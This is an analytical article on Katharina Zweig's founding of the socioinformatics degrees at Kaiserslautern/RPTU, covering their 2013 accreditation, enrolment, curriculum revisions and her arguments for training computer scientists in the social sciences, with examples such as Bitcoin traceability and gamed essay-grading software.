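# Katharina Zweig and the founding of socioinformatics as a degree and a discipline

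## How the degree was founded

Socioinformatics (in German, *Sozioinformatik*) is the study of how software and the people, organisations and societies that use it affect each other. The Technical University of Kaiserslautern, in south-western Germany, began to offer bachelor's and master's degrees in socioinformatics in the winter semester of 2013/14. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig led the design of the degrees, which combine computer science with sociology, psychology, economics, law and ethics. The university's successor, which also has a campus in Landau, is called RPTU.

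Socioinformatics researchers analyse software and the people, organisations and rules around it as a single socio-technical system. RPTU gives three examples in its description of the degree. Germany's Pirate Party used a program called LiquidFeedback to reach its internal decisions. Trading programs buy and sell so fast that they can destroy share values within minutes. In 2012 the public learned of a research project that was to judge people's creditworthiness from their contacts on social networks, and resistance was so strong that the institutes involved soon dropped it. RPTU does not suggest that the code was the problem. Burger, Krafft and Schwikal (2018), in *Zertifikatsangebot zum Themenfeld „Sozioinformatik“*, a Kaiserslautern working report, add that the technical and social parts of such a system shape each other.

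Technology assessment (*Technikfolgenabschätzung*) means working out in advance how a technology is likely to affect people and institutions. In *Von der theoretischen Informatik zur Sozioinformatik*, Zweig (2015) recalls being asked on a discussion panel whether Bitcoin would be suitable for use across Germany. Answering that question requires some knowledge of the algorithms and a reasonable guess about how millions of ordinary users will behave. She built the degree to train people who can supply both.

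### Zweig's path to Kaiserslautern

Zweig finished a diploma in biochemistry at Tübingen in 2001 and a second one in bioinformatics, which applies computing to biological data, in 2006. By then she was more than three years into a doctorate on complex networks. These dates come from the Algorithm Accountability Lab's page about her, *Prof. Dr. Katharina Zweig*. After the doctorate she went to Budapest on a fellowship from the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. Griem, who chaired the jury for one of her later prizes, described her field there as statistical biophysics. She led a junior research group at Heidelberg from September 2009 and became a professor at Kaiserslautern in April 2012.

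Accounts of that appointment differ slightly. According to TU Braunschweig's *Computer scientist receives Abt Jerusalem Prize* (2022), Zweig's 2012 post was in graph theory and the analysis of complex networks, which fits her own description of her group in 2015. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research, says in *Katharina Anna Zweig Wins 2019 Communicator Award* (2019) that she became head of the Algorithm Accountability Lab in 2012. It was the same group, but it took that name only in 2017. Her first post was at W2, the middle of the three German professorial grades, and she moved up to W3, the highest, in June 2023. When she led the design of the degree, she was a newly appointed theorist whose job title did not mention society.

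Her research had been heading that way, though. A network here is a set of points with links between them, such as people and their friendships. Researchers have some 60 measures for ranking the points by importance, and Zweig wanted to know why there were so many. One answer, from the network researcher Steve Borgatti, was that the right measure depends on what passes along the links. News, influenza and mutual support each spread differently, so each needs its own measure. Interpreting a ranking of people in a social network therefore requires knowing the social process behind it. Zweig studied the general question of when a method of network analysis permits a conclusion about the real world, and published her results in a book, *Network Analysis Literacy*. The new name came about because her group later extended this question to data science as a whole, including the quality and fairness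 of software that makes or supports decisions about people.

Some of her results also had clear social consequences. In 2012, she and her colleagues showed that a platform like Facebook can infer relationships between two people who are not members.

### From the application to the first students

German degree programmes go through accreditation, in which outside reviewers examine the programme and an agency then decides whether to award it a quality seal, sometimes with binding conditions. Kaiserslautern applied to ASIIN, an agency for technical and scientific subjects, for two seals, ASIIN's own and that of the national accreditation foundation. The application is dated 12 March 2013, eleven months after Zweig took up her professorship. ASIIN's published file on the case (2013) is the fullest record of how the degree came about.

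The university asked for a bachelor's degree of six semesters and 180 credit points and a master's degree of four semesters and 120 credit points. A credit point, the European unit of study load, stands for 30 hours of work at Kaiserslautern, so the bachelor's nominally takes 5,400 hours and the master's 3,600. Each degree was to admit 50 new students a year.

The Department of Computer Science needed lecturers from the social sciences and from business studies and economics to teach the courses on society, psychology, the economy and law. The deans of those two departments agreed to secure the teaching for 50 new students in each degree, and the university senate based its decision to set up the programme on that promise. Both deans then voted on the programme in the senate, which ASIIN counted as a second consent. ASIIN gives no date for the vote, but it took place before 23 August 2013,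 when the university answered a report in which ASIIN's reviewers had relied on it.

The other departments had their own reasons to agree. The university told the reviewers that the social scientists liked the new degrees because they would help them argue for a larger department and more professors. The arrangement was also reciprocal, since the social scientists' own master's in cognitive science depended on teaching from the computer scientists. The degree therefore needed few new resources to start, as much of the non-computing part could come from existing courses. However, the reviewers suspected that the selection of courses was based partly on what the departments had available.

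Five reviewers visited Kaiserslautern on 24 May 2013: three professors from other universities and colleges, a former manager at the IT firm T-Systems GEI, and a student from Heidelberg. They welcomed the plan and approved of the department's earlier talks with possible employers, including hospitals. These employers had indicated a need for such graduates. The reviewers were puzzled that the university meant to open the master's in the same autumn as the bachelor's, which could not produce graduates for another three years. The university replied that it was not advertising the master's and wanted it to start small, so that staff could build up the courses slowly and supervise the first students closely. Applicants from other degrees could fill gaps by taking up to 60 credit points of extra bachelor's courses.

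ASIIN's commission accredited both degrees on 27 September 2013, days before the winter semester. The accreditation seals were to run until 30 September 2019 at most, and the university had a year to meet four conditions. Three were largely paperwork. The university needed examination rules that were in force, complete course descriptions, and rules on recognising credits from elsewhere that complied with the Lisbon Convention, the international agreement on the subject. The fourth condition, by far the most serious, required the university to connect the participating subjects more closely. Teaching still began that winter. The department revised both study plans for students entering from winter 2019/20, as the first accreditation period was ending.

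### How many students came

In her 2015 essay, Zweig gives an early count of about 30 students. She cites a web text in its version of 18 November 2014, so the count dates from at least a year after the start, when two intakes had begun. It is low compared with the 200 students that two full intakes would have brought at 50 places a year in each degree, or even the 100 in the bachelor's alone.

The comparison is a little harsh, because fifty was the number the departments had undertaken to teach, not a forecast, and the university was deliberately holding back the master's. Zweig also does not split her figure between the two degrees or mention how many students had already left. Still, even if all 30 were in the bachelor's, that degree had filled less than a third of its places.

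A brief search found no later figures for enrolment and none for graduates. In 2013 the university told the reviewers that it would leave the bachelor's open to everyone with the usual entrance qualification, and would consider criteria such as school marks or an application essay if applicants outnumbered places. In 2026, RPTU's *Socioinformatics*, the current prospectus page for the bachelor's, still lists no restriction on admission. This suggests that applicants have never far outnumbered places, though it isn't proof, because universities leave degrees open for other reasons too.

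The share of women is just as hard to establish. The university told ASIIN that it hoped to attract markedly more women than other computing degrees did, but it gave no percentage, and the same search found no later figure. First-year students could take an optional seminar on how a university works, because women in particular seemed more likely to drop out or switch if they felt they did not belong. The department also preferred tutors who had taken a course that covered addressing men and women alike, since tutors often encouraged the two unequally in exercise classes.

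Employers' demand looked less certain a few years later than it had in 2013. Between 2015 and 2017 the department worked on a part-time version for people with jobs, with three certificates that a student could extend to a master's by writing a thesis. Burger and colleagues looked for demand in the region around Kaiserslautern through company interviews, a population survey and job advertisements, and found no clear sign of it. Employers hardly ever advertised for a socioinformatician. The team estimated a target group of about 148,750 people by scaling up from the 31 of 521 survey respondents who worked in a related field and could qualify for admission. This is an estimate of how many people might be eligible and doesn't show how many would want to enrol. The team went ahead with the plan anyway, citing the growing importance of the research field. Its findings concern further education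 in one region of mostly small and medium-sized firms, and they do not show that graduates of the full degree struggled to find work.

### Who deserves the credit

In her 2015 essay, Zweig writes that she built up the degree "federführend" within the department, meaning that she took the lead in a job several people shared. Her university page uses the same word for her part in the design. Others have described her role more strongly. The DFG credits her with having "established" the course, and Research Professional News reported in 2017 that she had won the Ars Legendi prize, a German award for university teaching worth €25,000, for creating it. But prize announcements are meant to honour one person, so they are weak evidence of how a group divided its work.

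RPTU's *Social Informatics*, an interview with the student Benjamin Stopp, gives a more modest version, in which Zweig "helped develop" the degree. Those are Stopp's words about something that happened years before he enrolled, so they are hardly a correction by the university. The university's own note at the end of the interview matters more. It credits the departments of computer science, business studies and economics, and social sciences with developing the bachelor's together. That agrees with the accreditation file, in which the university presents the design as the computer science department's work and the teaching as a joint commitment.

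These accounts are consistent if "founder" means the lead designer. Zweig led the work within computer science, and the department's website still lists her as the contact for the degree. She could not have opened it without the deans, who promised to provide the lecturers, or the senate, which voted for it. She also did not found the field of research, since Burger and colleagues trace public interest in it back to the 1990s.

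## Zweig's argument for training computer scientists in the social sciences

In her 2015 essay for the German computing journal *Informatik Spektrum*, Zweig argues that technology assessment for software needs trained computer scientists, because only they can still judge what an algorithm's results mean and how reliable those results are. But knowledge of computing alone isn't enough to predict how individuals, organisations or a whole society will respond, so she wants computer scientists to also learn economic models of incentives, physicists' models of self-organisation, how people make decisions, and some law and ethics.

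She concludes from this that the same students should learn all of these subjects. Her conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that one person needs both kinds of knowledge. A computer scientist and a sociologist could instead work together.

### Where the argument came from

Zweig learned from network research that a calculation can be correct while its interpretation is wrong. On her university page, she calls *Revisiting the foundations of network analysis* (2009), by the American sociologist Carter Butts, "eye-opening". Butts argued that network analysis works only if researchers represent the problem by the right network, which requires deciding what counts as a point and what counts as a link. *Statistical inference links data and theory in network science* (2022) summarises his position that building a network is a theoretical act and that researchers should state and examine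 the assumptions behind it.

*UCI profs weigh in on growth of network analysis* (2009), a news item from the School of Social Sciences at his university, UCI, gives his example. Early network models led some researchers to believe that a few people with very many sexual partners drove the spread of HIV, which would have meant that health campaigns should concentrate on those few. Later models included more about each relationship and indicated that the type of partner, the length of relationships and their overlap may matter more than the number of partners. The early models could therefore have misled a health ministry even if their calculations were correct.

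In 2012 Zweig and three colleagues published *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012), a study whose social consequences were even easier to see. They asked whether a platform could work out which non-members know each other. A platform has a record of the friendships between its members. When members upload their email address books, this also gives it their contacts outside the platform. It has no data on the links among those outsiders and would have to guess them.

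Nobody can observe all the contacts in a society, so the team simulated one. They took the Facebook friendship networks of students at five US universities and treated each as a complete society. They labelled some students as members and the rest as non-members, hid the links among the non-members, and had a machine-learning program predict those links. The program used only the pattern of contacts, such as how many acquaintances two people shared. In the main test, it learned from four universities and made predictions for the fifth. The team also varied the share of students who were members, the share of members who uploaded their address books, and the way people joined, from individual decisions to whole circles of friends signing up in turn.

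*You are who knows you*, a shorter account by Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, reports results for cases where at least half of the people were members and at least 40% of members shared their contacts. At four of the five universities, the program scored above 0.85 on a standard measure called AUC under all but one of the joining models. AUC is the probability that the program ranks a pair who know each other above a pair who don't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The team also checked the pairs that the program rated most likely, taking the top 1,000 if there were 1,000 hidden links. At three universities, at least 40% of those pairs knew each other under all but two of the joining models. In Heidelberg University's *What Online Social Networks May Know about Non-members* (2012), Hanselmann calls this a 20-fold improvement on guessing. The gain is so large because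 very few of the possible pairs know each other.

These results come from a simulation that assumes non-members have the same patterns of contacts as members and email contacts resemble Facebook friendships. The team gives reasons for both assumptions but had no data on real non-members. The study therefore shows what a platform could probably do, but it is not evidence that Facebook did it. At a hit rate of 40%, six in ten of the supposed acquaintances on the list are false. Anyone who saw only the 0.85 could easily miss these errors, which would matter a great deal if the police were using the list.

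### Can only computer scientists judge an algorithm?

The essay's best support for this claim is the case of the film company Netflix, which had published customers' film ratings under pseudonyms. Researchers matched these with ratings on the Internet Movie Database, where some people had used their real names, and uncovered ratings those people had never made public. A woman suing as "Jane Doe" feared that the data would out her as a lesbian. Netflix settled, changed its privacy rules and cancelled a planned second release. Neither data set looked dangerous by itself, and only people who knew what one could compute from the two together could see the problem.

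Still, "only" is too strong, and Zweig's own career is the best evidence against it. A sociologist wrote the article that changed her view of network methods. Steve Borgatti, whose work on what flows through a network also influenced her, wrote the foreword to her book *Network Analysis Literacy* (Zweig, 2016). He finds physical and social scientists equally likely to apply network measures without thinking. So some people outside computer science can judge these methods, and a technical education doesn't guarantee that someone will judge them well.

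Zweig could fairly reply that Butts and Borgatti know the mathematics of networks as well as most computer scientists do. But her claim would then be that people need a command of the method and the data, however they acquired it. The position in *Sozioinformatik*, the 2021 textbook that grew out of her introductory lectures, is closer to this revised claim. In it, Zweig, Krafft and colleagues ask that technology assessment for such systems be anchored in computer science, which leaves room for others to take part.

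### Predicting how people will react

The essay's worked example is the panel question of whether Bitcoin would suit the whole of Germany. Bitcoin users pay each other from numbered addresses, and a public ledger, the blockchain, records every payment but no names. A careful user can stay anonymous by changing addresses often.

Zweig expected that most users would not keep changing addresses to cover their tracks, because people care less about anonymity in practice than in theory, and some had even chosen "123456" as their password. Businesses had reason to keep one address, since they need to look trustworthy and a new one might confuse customers. Customers would leave their full names and postal addresses with shops and auction sites, and someone could then combine those details with the ledger, much as the researchers had combined the two sets of film ratings. Zweig was sure that a tool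 for doing so would eventually appear. She predicted that most ordinary users would be identifiable, and that only professional users who cared a great deal about anonymity, probably criminals in particular, would keep it.

Her forecast about ordinary users has held up well, though largely because of the records kept by the exchanges where people buy their bitcoins. Lazy habits matter less than Zweig assumed, because many wallet programs now create new addresses automatically. The forecast was also less daring than it may seem. *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, by Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues, had already shown in 2013 how to group addresses that probably belong to one owner. For example, addresses that pay jointly in a single transaction usually do. In many countries, exchanges must by law check customers' identities, and investigators can demand the records. A stranger with the right software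 can often group addresses but usually needs such records to put a name to them.

Zweig's prediction about criminals has been less accurate. In 2021 American investigators recovered about 64 of the 75 bitcoins that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid to extortionists. In 2022 they seized more than 94,000 bitcoins from the 2016 theft at the exchange Bitfinex. The ledger is permanent, so a thief can't erase a mistake, and investigators can follow it up years later. Some criminals stay hidden by using services that mix many people's coins or by moving to currencies designed to conceal payments. Nobody knows how many, because the known cases are mostly those in which investigators succeeded.

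The example supports Zweig's claim that computing isn't enough, since her correct prediction depended on how people behave. It also shows that a broad education offers little protection against missing the decisive factor. She used psychology and economics, but the law on identity checks was the main thing that made ordinary users traceable, and law was on her own list of necessary subjects.

RPTU's example of the abandoned credit-scoring project raises a similar difficulty. RPTU doesn't name the parties, which were Schufa, by far the largest credit bureau in Germany, and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam. According to The Local, the radio station NDR Info and the newspaper *Die Welt* had obtained internal papers about a planned "Schufa Lab". The ideas under discussion included taking people's addresses from their Facebook, Xing and Twitter profiles. DW reports that the partners saw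 the project as basic research. The institute cancelled the contract on 8 June 2012, amid protests, and blamed misunderstandings among the public in its press release, *Schufa-Forschungsprojekt gekündigt* (2012).

Foreseeing that Germans would object hardly required a new degree, but what happened next was harder to predict. A year later, in *Willst du einen Kredit?*, Meister reported on the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org that other companies had long since taken up the practice Schufa had dropped. One of them, Lenddo, looked at loan applicants' Facebook friends. The protest had stopped Schufa's project but not the wider practice, perhaps because Germans can hardly avoid Schufa, while people choose whether to approach a start-up lender. A useful assessment in 2012 would have had to predict both that protest would stop Schufa and that other companies would carry on.

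### How the textbook models effects

Zweig and colleagues open their textbook with the example of software used, mainly in the United States, to grade essays. Tests such as the GRE and TOEFL, which often help decide university admissions, produce thousands of essays. Human graders are expensive and don't always agree. Software was meant to be cheaper and to treat every text alike.

The systems the textbook describes measured features that tend to go with good marks from human graders, such as longer sentences, unusual nouns, and phrases like "in contrast to this", rather than assessing the argument. One of them, e-rater, judged organisation by the number of paragraphs and their average length. Several early systems gave Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which is 271 words long, only 2s and 3s. Les Perelman of MIT then built a program called BABEL that produced meaningless essays with the right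 features, and several widely used systems gave them top marks. The testing organisation ETS responded with software to detect BABEL's essays.

Language models can now assess whether an essay is convincing or factually correct, which the textbook treats as beyond any computer, but its main point doesn't depend on that limit. Long sentences indicated good writing only as long as students had no reason to write them to gain marks. The grading software changed what the textbook calls the incentive structure, roughly the rules and processes that determine which behaviour leads to which result. Testing organisations could save money, and candidates could gain marks through tricks. Universities might then have to spend more on checking applications because the marks were less informative. Candidates will also look for whatever a newer grading system rewards.

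To analyse such a case, Zweig and colleagues first describe the technology and identify the people and organisations involved. They then draw and analyse an effect graph (*Wirkungsgefüge*), a diagram in which points stand for quantities and arrows for the influence of one quantity on another. The last step is a search for countermeasures if the analysis began with an effect that people had already noticed, or what the textbook calls "second-thoughts thinking" (*Zweite-Gedanken-Denken*) if it began with a new technology.

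Each arrow in an effect graph has a direction and a sign. The sign is positive if a rise in the first quantity raises the second, and negative if it lowers the second. A closed loop of arrows reinforces any change if it has an even number of negative arrows, including zero, and damps the change if the number is odd.

The textbook's foreword contains a reinforcing loop. On 18 May 2019 a search engine completed the words "Merkel ist" with a phrase blaming Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, for Brexit. Some users would follow the suggestion out of curiosity. The search engine would count their clicks as interest and might show the phrase more often, so both arrows are positive. The essay case can form a damped loop. As universities rely more on automatic marks, more candidates learn the tricks, which makes the marks less informative and gives universities less reason to rely on them.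 Only the arrow from tricks to the value of the marks is negative.

Drawing this kind of graph makes an analyst write down side effects that are easy to forget. Krafft (2021) introduced the method in *Vorstellung eines sozioinformatischen Analyseansatzes zur Technikfolgenabschätzung in Anlehnung an Vesters Sensitivitätsmodell*, a bachelor's thesis he completed under Zweig in 2015. He explains the need for it with an experiment by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, in which 12 people from different fields each tried to improve life in Tanaland, a simulated region of East Africa. All of their attempts ended in disaster. Some players had mice, rats and monkeys killed to protect the harvest, after which insects multiplied and big cats turned to the cattle. Krafft notes that 12 people are too few to prove much, but Dörner said that none of the problems required specialist knowledge. If that's right,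 learning more subjects would not have been enough, and the players mainly needed practice in following effects from one area into another.

Krafft adapted a model by the biochemist Frederic Vester and tried it on the ride-hailing company Uber. Vester had proposed eight rules for whether a complex system can survive, and he believed they were universal. Krafft found that only half applied to socio-technical systems. The textbook therefore says only that an analyst can model some human reactions and predict some of those. The signs in a graph don't give the size or speed of an effect, so a graph can show that candidates have a reason to game a test, but not whether 2% or 60% of them will.

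Butts's warning also applies to effect graphs, which are networks whose points the analyst chooses. A Bitcoin graph that left out the identity checks at exchanges would have led to the same forecast Zweig made in 2015.

### One person or a team?

The method also helps with the step that the essay leaves out. Specialists could divide much of the work, with a computer scientist describing the software and a sociologist or economist identifying the people involved and what they want. BABEL is a good example of what such a group can do, since Perelman, whose field was the teaching of writing, built the program with help from students. Zweig and colleagues similarly argue in their foreword that developers would have made better decisions together with experts from other fields and members of the public.

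The best reply is in Zweig's book on network analysis. She distinguishes people who have data from people who devise methods, and wants each group to be literate in the other's work. A method expert needs to know how the data came about and how many of the recorded links are likely to be false. Data experts often leave this out of their publications because everyone in their field knows it. An outsider who doesn't know enough to ask won't find out, even when working alongside a data expert. Drawing an effect graph involves the same problem, since an arrow from a piece of software to a person's behaviour makes sense only to someone who understands both the software and the behaviour.

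This is a good argument for having at least one such person in a team. It is a weaker argument for a whole degree, because literacy in this sense might take only a few courses or a few years of working together. Zweig also does not compare people trained in both areas with mixed teams of specialists, so it remains open which predicts better.

Breadth also has a drawback that bears directly on Zweig's claim about judging algorithms. To make room for the other subjects, RPTU left advanced mathematics and theoretical computer science out of the original degree, though these are the subjects in which students learn to prove what an algorithm can and can't do. The department seems to have recognized the problem, since its 2019 revision considerably expanded the formal foundations.

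## What students learn and whether the subjects are joined

In June 2026 RPTU issued new rules for both socioinformatics degrees, which apply to students starting from the winter semester of 2026/27. The rules set how much of each subject students must take, but contain less information about integration, which means combining the methods of several subjects to answer one question. A student could take courses in databases and sociology without ever using the two together.

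### The bachelor's degree

RPTU's *Prüfungsordnung für den Bachelorstudiengang Sozioinformatik* (2026) divides the bachelor's 180 credit points into 65 for computer science, at least 40 for society, at least 46 for a part named socioinformatics, and 12 for the thesis. Students can earn up to 17 more in courses from almost anywhere in the university.

The computer science part is a shortened version of an ordinary computing education. Its largest modules are programming (10 points), linear algebra and analysis (9), algorithms and data structures (8) and information systems (8). Students also take artificial intelligence, a second programming module, statistics, software engineering, communication systems and secure systems, at 4 to 6 points each. All of these are compulsory, but there is no compulsory module on the theory of computation or on how computer hardware works.

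The society part covers many more subjects with fewer points. Everyone takes civil law (6 points), game theory (6), sociology (5) and ethics in computing (4). Game theory is the mathematics of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others do. Students also take at least 6 points of economics and 3 to 6 of psychology. Each point represents 30 hours of work, including reading and exam preparation, so a student can graduate after 150 hours of sociology and 90 of psychology.

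A further 10 points go to courses in philosophy, psychology, sociology, law or economics. A student who put all of these and the whole free choice into sociology could reach 32 points, if the university offered enough suitable courses. Graduates can therefore have anything from little more than introductory courses to a respectable minor in one social subject.

Two gaps stand out. Civil law deals with relations between private parties, such as contracts, so students may never study rules like those on identity checks at exchanges, which Zweig overlooked in her Bitcoin forecast. And although RPTU lists the methods of empirical social research in the degree's contents, no compulsory module has them in its title. Students learn statistics, but that does not teach them to design a survey or conduct an interview.

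### Which modules combine the subjects?

The part named socioinformatics includes some ordinary computing, such as web development (8 points), although its name suggests that it joins the subjects. Human-computer interaction (at least 4) draws on psychology but has long been a normal part of computer science. The largest module is a 10-point project on agile methods, a way of developing software in short rounds with frequent feedback. Whether it involves any social science depends on what the students have to build.

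An overview of socioinformatics (8 points) and two seminars on topics in the field (4 each) are the modules most likely to join the subjects. Discrete models of complex systems (8) probably belongs with them, because in 2013 the university described an earlier version as the degree's central course. With the ethics module from the society part, these total 28 points, or about 16% of the degree.

This count relies mostly on titles, which are weak evidence. The modelling module has had three names since 2013, and its current one no longer refers to "socioinformatic systems". A lecturer can also bring social questions into a web development course, or leave them out of a seminar.

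RPTU's *Studienanleitung*, a guide to the previous version of the degree, has a good example of what an integrating course could teach. A search engine needs a crawler, which collects web pages, and a ranker, which orders them for a particular query. Building the crawler requires knowledge of databases and distributed computing, but hardly any knowledge of society. But the ranker determines what counts as relevant, and website owners try to manipulate it to get more people to see their pages, so its designers have to anticipate how people will respond. Separate courses on databases and sociology could each cover part of this without teaching how the parts are connected.

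Only some of the courses that combine the subjects count towards the final grade. The overview module, for which students write a term paper over two weeks, and the modelling module, for which they take an oral exam, both count. The two seminars and the agile project don't, and students only have to pass them. The thesis is weighted at three times its credit points and makes up more than a fifth of the final grade.

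### The master's degree

The master's gives students far more freedom. Under RPTU's *Prüfungsordnung für den Masterstudiengang Sozioinformatik* (2026), the only compulsory module apart from the 30-point thesis is an 8-point course on advanced concepts of socioinformatics. Students need at least 28 points in socioinformatics (including that course), 12 in a branch of computer science such as data science or robotics, 10 in advanced software engineering and 15 in the social subjects. They can choose up to 25 more points.

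Master's students can take all 15 points in the social subjects from a single one, so they can study sociology or law in some depth. The master's rules are also more explicit than the bachelor's rules about joining the subjects. Every master's student takes a seminar and an 8-point project, and both must be on topics with "socioinformatic aspects". The bachelor's list has no such requirement for the agile project.

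### The dispute of 2013

ASIIN's reviewers judged the original plan by the university's aims. Bachelor's graduates were supposed to be able to analyse and evaluate the economic, social and legal consequences of introducing software, and the reviewers wanted to know which courses would teach this.

The plan relied heavily on introductory courses from other departments, such as psychology, business studies and sociology. According to ASIIN, the university defended this as deliberate. It wanted students to be able to work with people from those fields, rather than to know each subject deeply, and thought it important that they attend the ordinary lectures with students from other academic cultures. It also argued that once students had the basics, they could teach themselves whatever else their jobs required.

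This defence has some merit, because a sociology course made for computer scientists might leave out the habits of thought that make the two groups hard for each other to understand. It also resembles the argument in Zweig's book on network analysis that people who work together should be literate in each other's fields. But talking to a sociologist and assessing the social consequences of software are different skills, and the university had promised both.

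The reviewers doubted that students could connect the subjects by themselves. They thought lecturers had to teach the connections actively and reflect on them with students, especially in courses on the areas where the subjects meet. Their objection was stronger because the university had told them that socioinformatics did not yet have a unified theoretical approach, so students would have had to work out alone what their professors were still researching.

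The students who spoke to the reviewers couldn't see the connection between the subjects either. It seemed to them that students worked through the subjects in blocks, one after another. Their evidence is useful but limited, since they came from related degrees and nobody had yet studied socioinformatics. The lecturers named courses in which they already combined subjects. The reviewers fully believed that the staff could teach this way, but they wanted the plan to provide for it.

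The reviewers also disagreed with the university about projects, which the university considered the main way to teach the intended skills. The university counted five across the two degrees, including both theses. The reviewers counted three, because they thought a project should involve teamwork, different roles and time management, and a thesis doesn't.

The university replied in August 2013 with several changes and promises:

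- a lecture series on socioinformatics in practice, worth 2 points, to show how the subjects connect
- topics that crossed subject boundaries for the projects, the term paper and the theses
- a new 3-point course on data protection law, which the reviewers had suggested

It also argued that 44 of the bachelor's 180 points already involved project work. The local firm Adrena was to run one of the two agile projects and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) the other.

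The reviewers welcomed the data protection course and accepted the university's figures on projects. But they wanted courses to connect the subjects systematically throughout the degree, and they did not think a first-semester lecture series and well-chosen later topics achieved this. They were right about the lecture series, which at 2 points made up about 1% of the degree.

ASIIN's own committee for computer science then pointed out that it could not tell from the reviewers' wording when they would consider the subjects connected well enough, so it proposed asking for a written concept. The accreditation commission agreed, and the final condition required a binding concept and more content specific to socioinformatics. This made the condition easier to check, but also easier to meet, because a convincing document would satisfy the first half.

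### Did the university meet the condition?

It is not established that the university met ASIIN's 2013 condition. ASIIN had made the full period of accreditation depend on the university meeting its conditions in time. The department was still admitting students in 2019, and RPTU writes that both degrees "have been approved and adapted to the requirements in 2019", so the university likely submitted something that ASIIN accepted. But RPTU doesn't mention the 2013 condition, and the 2019 approval could rest on a different review with different questions.

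The later study plans are better evidence of what happened to the teaching. In the revised plan for 2019/20, the lecture series had become part of a larger overview module with an introductory course on socioinformatics. The university had not mentioned that course in its reply to the reviewers, so it probably added or enlarged the course afterwards. The modelling module now had 8 points, half of them for the analysis of complex networks, Zweig's own field. The integrating courses that the university named in 2013 totalled about 19 points, including the term paper. Comparable courses in the revised plan totalled 28.

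The department had also followed a smaller suggestion about requirements engineering, which is about finding out what a system has to do and for whom. The reviewers had asked why it came only in the master's and thought it might fit before the second bachelor's project. In the revised plan, students took it in the fifth semester and the project in the sixth.

Other features of that plan supported the old complaint about blocks. The sample timetable in RPTU's guide put the overview of socioinformatics in the first semester and the introduction to psychology in the last, alongside the thesis. Students who followed it would have written their term paper on the social and legal consequences of software before their first psychology lecture.

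### The revisions of 2019 and 2026

The stated purpose of the 2019 revision was to bring the compulsory modules closer to those of the computer science degree, in response to student feedback. This had little to do with integrating the subjects. Socioinformatics students now took the same 8-point module in combinatorics, probability and statistics as computer science students, plus 9 points of linear algebra and analysis. The guide's introduction still described the mathematics as reduced to statistics, but its list of modules contradicted this.

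TU Kaiserslautern's *Bachelorprüfungsordnung für die Studiengänge Informatik und Sozioinformatik* (2018), as amended up to 2022, gives the credit points for this version. The table compares them with those in the 2026 rules.

| Part of the bachelor's degree | Revised plan of 2019 | Rules of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and mathematics | 77 | 65 |
| Economics, including game theory | 12 | at least 12 |
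| Law | 12 | at least 6 |
| Sociology | 10 | at least 5 |
| Social and ethical questions of computing | 8 | at least 4 |
| Psychology | 3 | at least 3 |
| Further social subjects of the student's choice | 0 | at least 10 |
| Socioinformatics, including web development and projects | 46 | at least 46 |
| Free choice | 0 | up to 17 |
| Thesis | 12 | 12 |

The 2026 rules partly reverse the move towards computer science. They cut databases and information systems from 16 points to 8 and software engineering from 10 to 5. Socioinformatics students take their own 5-point statistics module instead of the 8-point one they shared with computer scientists. Artificial intelligence becomes compulsory for them, at 6 points.

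The points taken from computing, however, went to optional modules rather than compulsory social science. Compulsory law and sociology were both cut in half to make room for more choice. Previously, every module was compulsory, and only some offered a little choice of courses. Students now choose modules worth 40 points. This helps those who know what they want to specialise in and answers part of the university's original argument that students should be able to pick courses to suit a future job, but it does not ensure that they connect the subjects they choose.

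By the same rough count, the integrating modules still total 28 points. The two seminars have replaced the term paper on social and legal consequences and part of the module on social and ethical questions. The data protection course, the only curricular change that fully satisfied the reviewers in 2013, has no module of its own in either the 2019 or the 2026 plan. In 2019, a 3-point introduction to law for socioinformaticians may have covered the topic. That introduction is no longer compulsory in the 2026 plan, though students may be able to choose something similar.

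The current plan therefore partly answers the reviewers' objection. Students no longer depend on a 2-point lecture series to learn how the subjects fit together, and they can practise in seminars. But the rules don't require the sociology, law or economics courses to refer to software, or the agile project to examine its effects on anyone. The plan still leaves much of the work of joining the subjects to students and individual lecturers, which the reviewers had wanted to change.

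### What an integrated thesis involves

The thesis is a better test of whether the subjects are joined than any list of modules, because one student has to answer one question with whatever methods it needs. Political party content on TikTok, for example, is a suitable topic for a bachelor's thesis. A program can collect videos and count how often each party appears, but the student first has to decide what qualifies as party content. Including only official accounts would leave out supporters, who may reach more people.

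Explaining the numbers is harder still. One party's videos might turn up more often because of TikTok's recommendation software, the number of videos the party posts or the tastes of the users. Test accounts that behave in controlled ways could help separate these explanations, but a student would need a survey or an experiment with real people to find out whether the videos changed anyone's vote.

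The topic alone doesn't guarantee that a student will join the subjects, since they could write a competent program, count the videos and stop there. Bachelor's students get limited preparation for going further under the current rules, because political science is not among the five subjects from which they choose their additional 10 points in the society part. They would have to look for it under free choice or learn it while writing the thesis.

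## Is socioinformatics a discipline, and is a separate degree the right answer?

A student writing the TikTok thesis would have to borrow methods from computer science, statistics and political science, which raises the question of what socioinformatics has of its own. No authority decides what counts as a discipline, but an established one normally has its own questions, agreed methods, a way to train newcomers, places to publish, and academic posts in its name. Socioinformatics is strong on training newcomers but weaker on the other four.

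### Does it have its own questions and methods?

The field's central question is how software and society change each other. Researchers at the University of Siegen were asking it before the degree existed, under almost the same name. Rohde and Wulf's *Sozio-Informatik* (2011) appeared in *Informatik Spektrum*, the journal that later printed Zweig's essay. Burger and colleagues quote a passage in which Rohde and Wulf ask about influence in both directions.

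Methods are a bigger problem. In 2013 the university admitted to ASIIN's reviewers that the field had no unified theory, but said that research was continuing and that a workshop at the next annual meeting of the German Informatics Society (GI) would take the discussion further. The workshop took place in Koblenz that September, and Zweig, Neuser and colleagues (2014) edited the proceedings, *Socioinformatics*.

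In their introduction, the editors argue that the field is needed because newer software systems require new models of how people, organisations and software interact. Early software mostly made familiar tasks faster, as word processors did for typists. Newer systems make possible processes that had no equivalent before computers, such as running a power grid from many scattered renewable sources.

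The 11 chapters use largely different methods. One predicts new links in an online social network from how often its users interact. Another applies the sociologist Max Weber's theory of social action to companies in which people and software share the work. A third uses knowledge of social relationships to improve file distribution in peer-to-peer networks, which has little to do with effects on society. The editors hoped the workshop would become a regular meeting, but it isn't clear whether it did.

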